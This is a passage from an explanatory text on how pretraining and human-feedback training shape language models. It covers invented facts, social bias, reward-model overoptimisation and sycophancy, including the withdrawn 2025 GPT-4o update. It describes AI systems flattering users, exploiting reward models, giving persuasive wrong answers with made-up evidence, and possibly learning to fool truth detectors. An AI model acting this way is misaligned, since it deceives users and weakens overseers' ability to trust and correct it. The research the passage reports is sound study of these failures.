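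The effect of feedback is the hardest to isolate because developers seldom publish the same model before and after feedback training. One of the few direct comparisons, from 2022, found that InstructGPT added unsupported information about half as often as GPT-3. Naboulsi's more recent comparison, made within model families, suggests the opposite effect. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models show that a developer can now make a model decline most of the questions it can't answer. A penalty for wrong answers would be expected to have this result, but the scores alone can't show whether Google used one.

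## Social bias learned from text and changed by feedback

The second harm OpenAI named in 2020, after invented facts, was social bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model describes or treats people from different groups. Models learn the underlying associations in pretraining. Feedback has since changed much of what models write about a group named in the prompt, but it has had much less effect on the associations that appear when the prompt only hints at the group.

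### How a predictor learns and exaggerates an association

Suppose that when people write about someone in a certain occupation, the next pronoun is "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%. Perhaps 70% of the people in the job are men. Or perhaps the job is evenly split, but writers assume anyone who does it is a man, or they write more about the men in it. The loss is the same in all these cases, so a model that predicts well gives "he" a probability of 70%.

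Real training text differs from the labour market. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, sampled documents from Dolma, the text used to pretrain an early version of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. They looked for sentences that mention one of 220 occupations together with a gendered word. Female words were more common than male ones for only 28 of the occupations, and women's share of the mentions was generally lower than their share of jobs in US employment statistics. They also cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. A model that matched such text perfectly would also write about too few working women.

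The way software picks tokens can then exaggerate the association. If it samples from the model's probabilities, 70% of the pronouns are "he". At a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to 84%, and if the software always picks the most likely word, it is 100%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95% doesn't change a 70/30 split, but it turns a 96/4 split into 100/0.

Thaler and colleagues tried four sampling settings and found almost no difference in how often OLMo wrote about women. But their lowest temperature was 0.7, which would raise a 70% probability only to 77%, and none of the settings always picked the most likely word. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested temperatures as low as 0.2 and found that the newer OLMo 3, which tends to write about women, did so even more at low temperatures. Each increase of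 about 0.3 in temperature cut the odds of a female character by 29%.

Better prediction doesn't remove the association, because a model that gave each pronoun a 50% probability would have a higher loss than one that matched how often writers used each one. A more accurate model can also use weaker clues to a person's group, such as a name or a dialect, that a less accurate model would miss.

The loss is also a poor measure of bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a filter that discards some of a model's output. If every text has at least a probability ε of getting through, the filter can't raise the loss on a document of n tokens by more than −(ln ε)/n per token. For example, if a filter discards 90% of what a model writes about actresses, the loss on a 500-token document about an actress rises by at most (ln 10)/500, or less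 than 0.005 per token. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even though one hardly ever writes about women.

### What early base models wrote

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, gave language models openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". In one example, a version of GPT-2 described the man as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and the woman as a prostitute. They chose the examples to make a point, but also report that "prostitute" came up often.

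To measure the bias, Sheng and colleagues first tried programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative, but two of these rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. They therefore defined a new measure, regard, which is how well or badly a sentence makes the reader think of the person in it. People labelled about 300 sentences for regard, and the researchers trained a classifier on 212 of them. They then applied it to 500 continuations for each combination of group and opening, using two kinds of opening.

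When the opening was about a person's job, GPT-2's continuations showed lower regard for women than for men, for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people. When it was about a person's reputation, the continuations again showed lower regard for Black people and gay people, but they showed lower regard for men than for women. The classifier used to score regard was tested on only 30 sentences and got just under 80% of them right, so small differences between groups are weak evidence of bias. An older Google model was less biased overall than GPT-2.

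Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, studied toxicity instead, meaning language rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut them in half, and had five models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a widely used program for moderating comments. A small version of GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings. GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger and much better at predicting text, but it still did so for 50%. Its training text was deliberately similar to GPT-2's.

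These figures sound worse than they are because they count any opening that led to at least one toxic result in 25. A model that writes something toxic 2.6% of the time has a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts. That 2.6% rate is not far from the share of toxic documents in GPT-2's training text, which Gehman and colleagues estimated at 4.3%. At least 40,000 documents in that text came from links posted on one forum that Reddit later restricted.

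When the prompt was toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 88% of the time. *GLaM* (2021) tested a later and much larger model and also found that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt. We would expect this from a predictor that infers what kind of writer it is continuing.

### Filtering out toxic text

One remedy is to change the training text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents that the Perspective API rated as harmless, and the 48% fell to 23%. Blocking a list of swear words instead reduced it only to 43%, since text can be abusive without swearing.

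Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on filtered web text. Their strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. The share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%, and human raters also rated the filtered models less toxic.

The filtered model predicted text less well, with about the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size. This is the converse of the result for GPT-3, where better prediction did not reduce toxicity. Some of the increase in loss is harmless, because nobody needs a model to predict insults well. But the loss also rose for ordinary text, and it rose most for text about minority groups and women. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, and after filtering it did worse on those about actresses. Sentences about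 Hispanic Americans had been easier to predict than those about any other ethnic group tested, and their loss rose the most. Tweets in African American English were already hard to predict, because only 0.07% of the documents were in that dialect, and filtering widened the gap between them and other tweets.

The filtering program causes this. Such programs tend to give high toxicity scores to text in African American English and to text that mentions minority identities, partly because words like "gay" are common in insults. So the filter removes harmless and even favourable writing by and about these groups, and the model learns less about them. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the continuations the program still marked as toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters thought most of the highest-scoring continuations weren't toxic. They also judged the unfiltered model's continuations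 of tweets in the two dialects to be about equally toxic, but the program gave higher scores to those in African American English.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same side effect with other methods, including ones that steer a model while it writes. It argues that speakers of the dialect would have to switch to another or hide their identity to get good results. Welbl and colleagues don't think the side effect is unavoidable, and expect less biased classifiers to reduce it. Feedback carries the same risk, since a reward model that shares the classifier's mistake would also train a language model to avoid these groups.

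### What feedback changes and what it leaves

InstructGPT, an early model trained on feedback, did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and was less toxic only when the prompt asked for respectful text.

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) showed across three experiments that Anthropic's models produced less biased or discriminatory output when the prompt told them to avoid it. The effect appeared at 22 billion parameters and usually grew with model size and with more RLHF. The researchers attribute it to large models being able to follow instructions and having learned what stereotyping and discrimination are. A model that predicts human text well learns both prejudice and what people have written about prejudice, because the text contains a great deal of each.

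Later work disputes parts of this. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) rejects the threshold of 22 billion parameters. But *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues, from tests of models' behaviour and internal states, that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside comments when they revise an answer. Most users don't ask a model to avoid bias, so what it does without being asked matters more.

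Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this with dialect in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, later published in *Nature*). They prompted models to describe African Americans, and separately to judge people who wrote in African American English, without mentioning race. The models' open statements about African Americans were much more favourable than their judgements of the dialect's speakers. Models matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in imagined criminal trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback widened the gap, because it improved the open statements but left the prejudice against the dialect.

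This may be because, in the formula for the best model under RLHF, training changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities only if their rewards differ. Raters who compare answers about Black people will mark down an insult, and the reward model learns to do the same. But if raters never see two answers that differ because of the writer's dialect, the reward model can't learn to penalize the association, which stays roughly as it was after pretraining. This is only a possible explanation, since Hofmann and colleagues did not have access to the raters' comparisons.

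Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar gap without using dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, they first confirmed that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard tests. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people pair groups with words under time pressure. In their version, the prompt gives two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words, and the model assigns one of the names to each word. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most models that passed tests of explicit bias still paired names and words along stereotypical lines. *Could you be wrong* also tested ChatGPT by asking whether it could be wrong about its pairings, and ChatGPT immediately recognised the bias in them.

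*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the same method to newer models. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but they usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", whatever the prompt's language.

It is less clear how much these pairings matter. Psychologists have long disagreed about what the human test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the view that it reflects regularities in a person's surroundings rather than personal prejudice. Simple statistics of which words occur together reproduce many of the human results. On that view, a language model's pairings mostly show that it has learned which words go together, as it must to predict text. Hofmann's experiments are stronger evidence of possible harm because they involve decisions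 about people.

### The same models before and after post-training

Most tests of bias use only the finished assistant, so researchers can't tell from them which stage of training caused the result. Researchers can compare stages by using open models.

Thaler and colleagues had three versions of the first OLMo write more than three million texts about people in 220 occupations. The base model wrote about women even less often than its training text did. After supervised fine-tuning, its balance of men and women was much closer to US employment statistics. After further training with DPO, it wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. On a scale where 0 means an even split between men and women in every occupation, the training text scored 0.25, the base model 0.35, the fine-tuned model 0.21 and the final model 0.25, though the final model's imbalance was mostly in the opposite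 direction from the training text's. The final model still wrote about women least often in jobs that people associate with men.

Gadhia and colleagues repeated the exercise with OLMo 3 and added a stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They had each version of the model write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning.

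Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by the same number in every job increases the number of women without removing the stereotype. If the odds became 3.1 times as high, the base model's share of women would rise from 50% to 76% in one job, but from 2% to only 6% in another. In this experiment, occupation affected a character's gender far more than training did, and carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar pattern in ten other models. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men in only 5.

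It isn't clear what causes the increase. The largest rise came from supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to imitate demonstrations. But the demonstrations don't explain it, because they contain just 7.7% more female than male words and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men. Gadhia and colleagues also had to give the base model a different prompt, because it can't follow instructions, and this weakens the comparison. Thaler and colleagues had the same problem. However, the odds also rose between the later stages, which all had the same prompt.

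Hiring decisions are a harder test, because a difference between groups could keep someone from getting a job. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, had 29 models choose between made-up candidates for 177 occupations. The table compares the post-trained models with earlier experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. It shows how much more or less often a candidate from each group succeeded than an equally qualified candidate from the comparison group.

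| Candidate | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black, compared with White | 8% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 6% less often | 41% less often |

In ten pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training made the advantages for women and for Black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that post-training amplifies the role of group identity. But the base models gave almost no weight to the candidates' qualifications either, and post-training multiplied that weight by between 3.4 and 4.5. Much of the change may therefore come from models giving more weight to everything in the application. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates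 grew only a little, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates shrank.

The result for disability may differ because the training data had fewer relevant examples. Wang and colleagues found that, among the safety-related demonstrations for OLMo 3, those arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than similar demonstrations about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. To test whether this caused the difference, someone would have to retrain the model with more such examples about disability.

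The applications also stated each candidate's group openly, and Hofmann's and Bai's results suggest that models behave best in that situation. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) looked at this directly in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, giving eleven models four surveys that were each also given to several hundred people in Germany or the United States. In one survey, people and models rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were, as a landlord, to invite various applicants to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters rated them 0.18 points lower, and the post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. Such reversals were common but not universal among the post-trained models.

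Weeber and colleagues doubt that these models really favour the groups concerned. When the same models continued sentences from Wikipedia, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans, and more about actresses than about actors, although post-training reduced the difference. The researchers suggest that words like "trans" trigger a way of answering that the models learned in post-training, but they didn't check this by examining the models' internals.

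They also used BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. Many of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the test measures how much a model relies on stereotypes. According to the paper, post-training reduced this bias, but in its results the score fell only for the Qwen models, for example from 12.0 to 4.3. It rose from 2.2 to 11.9 for Mistral and from 2.3 to 8.6 for the smaller Llama, and stayed at 6.1 for the larger one. The increases may not show that post-training made these models more biased, because a base model will score close to zero if it misunderstands the questions and picks answers almost at random.

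Two studies that look beyond simple answers support the idea that post-training leaves the older associations in place. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the parts of OLMo 3's network most closely linked to biased output, and found that their distribution hardly changed over eight checkpoints of post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models show when they write as people from different groups. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order. Neither result rules out a change in behaviour, since a network can learn to express an association less often without losing it.

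### What a less biased model would do

Researchers can't say whether feedback has improved a model without deciding what the model should do, and they disagree about that. Suppose 90% of the nurses in some country are women, and a model writes a thousand stories, each about a nurse there. About 900 of those nurses should be women if the model should describe the world as it is, and about 500 if it should treat men and women alike. If it should do what its raters like, the number depends on their preferences.

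One argument for the first goal, matching the world, is that a story in which half the nurses are men misinforms readers about the job. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* raises this concern about misrepresenting the workforce but allows that extra female characters might weaken old stereotypes. An argument against the goal is that employment figures partly reflect past discrimination and differ from country to country. Gadhia and colleagues use these figures as a reference point but say that models need not match them. The goal looks much worse for decisions about individuals, because a model that accurately imitated employers would favour White applicants over equally qualified Black ones.

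Equal treatment is the natural standard for hiring, and the models in Wang and colleagues' study fail it for all three groups, including the two they favour. But American disability law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which means treating them differently where identical treatment would shut them out. Wang and colleagues suggest that this need for different treatment may be one reason why post-training has worked less well for disabled candidates.

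Even if everyone agreed on the right proportion, comparing answers would be a poor way to reach it. A single story about a nurse isn't biased, whether the nurse is female or male. The bias lies in the proportion over many stories, which someone comparing two at a time can't see. In the 70/30 example, if raters like stories about men and women equally, RLHF's target keeps the split at 70/30. If they give stories about women a reward only 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05, the odds of a female character rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and women's share goes from 30% to 76%. Only a difference of about 0.85β gives an even split, and raters have no way of aiming for it. This could explain some of the overshoot in models trained on preferences, but not the rise that Gadhia and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning.

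RLHF pursues the third goal, reflecting the raters' views, by default, so the choice of raters matters. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to opinion poll questions with the American public's. Some were base models, and others had been trained on human feedback or demonstrations. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. The raters' own views may account for part of the shift, since nearly 90% of the InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey had a degree. The instructions that developers wrote for the raters may also have contributed.

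More recent comparisons suggest that the effect differs between developers. Weeber and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which post-trained models took more left-leaning positions than base models, which were fairly neutral. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined what models do when a person's own preference conflicts with the customs of their culture. Post-training moved Llama clearly and Qwen slightly towards the person's preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom.

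## When feedback rewards approval instead of the goal

Pretraining pushes a model towards what people would write, while RLHF pushes it towards what raters would approve of. This is usually closer to the intended goal, but raters can be misinformed, short of time or open to flattery, and the reward model that stands in for them makes its own mistakes. An answer that scores well because of such an error gets as much reward as one that deserves its score, so training makes both more likely.

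### Raters who share the misconception

Take the earlier example of a question that half of all people answer with the same misconception, and suppose the raters believe it as well. They give it a reward of +1, the right answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. With β = 0.5, the reweighting formula for RLHF gives very different models for the two kinds of rater:

| Answer | Starting share | After informed raters | After misinformed raters |
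|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 50% | 3% | 94% |
| Right answer | 30% | 89% | 1% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 8% | 5% |

Plain imitation would have left the right answer at 30%. A larger β limits the damage, and with β = 5 misinformed raters leave the right answer at 23%. But a larger β also limits the benefit when the raters are right.

Feedback can make a model almost always choose a misconception over the right answer, even when only a modest majority of raters prefer the misconception. Suppose 60% of raters prefer it and 40% prefer the right answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the misconception's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.5, the odds of the misconception against the right answer rise from 1.7:1 to 3.75:1, and with β = 0.1 they rise to about 96:1.

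More comparisons from the same raters don't help, because they only measure the mistake more precisely. Training the raters better helps up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues got their raters to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, but such training can't correct an error the researchers share. For tasks that people find hard to judge, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training other models to help with evaluation.

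### Pushing a reward model too hard

Even if the raters are right, the reward model only estimates their preferences. To test how far one could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisers against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with Reddit users' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labellers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

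Mapping the effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small reward models and checked its answers with the gold one. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these formulas:

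Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. According to the best-of-n formula, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak value. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

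Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean will then average 2 points above it in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

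Larger reward models withstood optimization better, as did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. Training them on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so their size mattered less than one might expect. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

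They didn't find a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so at best they help you pick the best of 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the best of a large number of answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A million comparisons therefore allow a gain only about 41% larger than a thousand do. The limit on KL should grow with the logarithm of M, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one may let the model start to exploit the reward model's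 errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for their smallest reward model, so the exact shape is uncertain. They tested the formula by selecting and reweighting answers a fixed model had already written, and haven't yet tried it with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

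DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original model each time was the most robust choice. Developers can also combine several reward models and use a cautious estimate, such as the lowest of their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious estimates substantially reduced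 overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models shared some faults.

The gold-model experiments use the gold score as the truth, so they measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people want. They give the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that perfectly predicted the human raters' judgments would still have rewarded the hand for this.

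### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy could still fall by up to 27%.

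To see whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of approval. Truthfulness also raised approval, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreeing with the user therefore earned some approval of its own, though raters didn't prefer agreement to truth in general.

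The researchers then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and used the reward model for Claude 2 to score different replies. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the sycophantic reply more often as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so they weren't defending their own beliefs. They also had no internet access, and may have been unable to tell which reply was right.

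It is less clear how much sycophancy the training adds. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

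The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a written principle, a request for truthful answers, to the start of the conversation it scored. A judge that always preferred the truth would still have done much better. The researchers asked a model to write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and a few of the replies corrected the user anyway. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the judge that always preferred the truth.

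### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

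This could happen when developers add weighted rewards together. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 1.5 points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The candid answer has the higher total if the ratings have less than 40% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal hasn't changed. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change on its own.

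OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the version based on the users' response. In its earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up given today doesn't show whether the user will later regret acting on a flattering reply.

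OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Such a principle has an effect only if the reward or the tests before release reflect it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when trials with users look good.

### More recent measurements of sycophancy

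Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which stage of training had made Claude 2 sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, to find where sycophancy begins. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version did so to some extent. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely. Some post-trained versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so rewards for approval can't be the only cause. Demonstrations of a polite assistant may be enough to teach a model to back down.

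A remedy for one kind of sycophancy may not work on another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations where a user puts pressure on the model. A program could identify the kind from the resulting text only 58% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers label answers sycophantic without checking how people perceive them, which leaves some doubt about what the tests measure. Their objection matters more when a model praises a poem than when it abandons a correct answer.

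### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

If raters approve of whatever looks correct, training might make wrong answers more convincing without making right ones more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and raters had three minutes to judge each one. The other wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes and could run tests. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but the raters approved of more answers and made more mistakes:

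| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The raters spent as much time on the answers after RLHF as before. In the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote.

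These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original experiments that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and say that these may account for much of the effect. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The figures in the table may still describe how well people judged those models, but they aren't a reliable guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

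Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves, but it was a poor substitute for human judgement. The obvious remedy is to use better automatic checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

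When there is no automatic check, another model can help raters by criticising an answer, writing test cases or arguing the other side in a debate. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this kind of help don't include subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

### What a warm style costs

Users may well reward a sympathetic tone, and tone can affect accuracy even without a reward. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported in *Nature* in 2026 that making models warmer made them less accurate. According to The Indian Express, they trained GPT-4o and four open models to use more caring and validating language, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The warmer models were 60% more likely to give a wrong answer than the originals, an average difference of 7.43 percentage points. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness,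 and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

The study shows that a warm style made the models less accurate, but the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect. The result could arise because language models learn from many kinds of writers. Those who write warmly often soften difficult truths to avoid conflict, so a model that learns to write like them may also pick up their tendency to agree. If so, feedback that favours warmth could reduce accuracy even when no rater approves a false statement. The models were fairly small or old, and the researchers acknowledge that newer ones might behave differently.

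### Whether a predictor is the safer starting point

Some AI safety researchers think these failures make a pure predictor a safer starting point than a model trained on feedback. They argue that if a predictor shifted its probabilities to serve some aim of its own, its loss would rise and training would undo the shift. On this view, a predictor can write a liar's words without sharing the liar's aims. Training on reward doesn't give this protection, because a model that only appears honest can score as well as an honest one. A base model also learns from trillions of tokens, while a reward model learns from far fewer judgements, made by people with their own biases.

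Suppose developers use a detector to read a model's internal activity, and reward the model whenever the detector indicates that the model is telling the truth. The model may learn to fool the detector. If the developers then train a second model only to predict the first one's text, it will write the same things, but its internal activity should be easier to interpret because nothing has trained it to fool the detector.

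Other researchers find this unconvincing. In both cases we know what quantity training optimised, but not what the network has learned to pursue, if anything. A predictor that continues a scheming character's story still produces the scheming, and if software carries out what it writes, the harm is the same. It also isn't obvious why predicting web text should be safe in a way that predicting careful demonstrators isn't. Stiennon and colleagues made a related point in 2020, suggesting that a car that imitates human drivers may be much less safe than one trained on people's preferences about driving.

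The KL penalty also makes the distinction less clear, because it directs RLHF towards a model that Korbak and colleagues regard as a predictor updated on new evidence. If training reached that target and the reward were sound, the result would resemble a predictor with a well-chosen prompt. The argument for predictors is stronger when the penalty is weak or the reward is easy to exploit. It may also become stronger as models improve. Gao and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model, unlike those they tested, could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and that their scaling laws might then no longer hold.

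The experiments so far don't settle the matter. In Yao and colleagues' results, base models do better on one behaviour, as they rarely abandon an answer under pressure. But base models also repeat misconceptions and continue toxic prompts with more toxic text. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly spotted sabotaged code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own RLHF-trained model, the detector did little better than chance. This fits the worry that feedback makes a model's faults harder to detect from its internal workings, but the reported bugs may have affected this result too, and the model trained to write sabotaged code wasn't a pure predictor.

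## How much can be done without feedback

Feedback can train a model to flatter people or to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so it matters how much developers could improve a model with prediction alone. They can fine-tune it on a few very good demonstrations, write a better prompt, label the pretraining text by quality, or add new text to it. These methods work better than one might expect, given the gap between probable text and good answers. But someone still has to decide which text is good, often by relying on people's votes or on models that were themselves trained with feedback.

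### A thousand demonstrations

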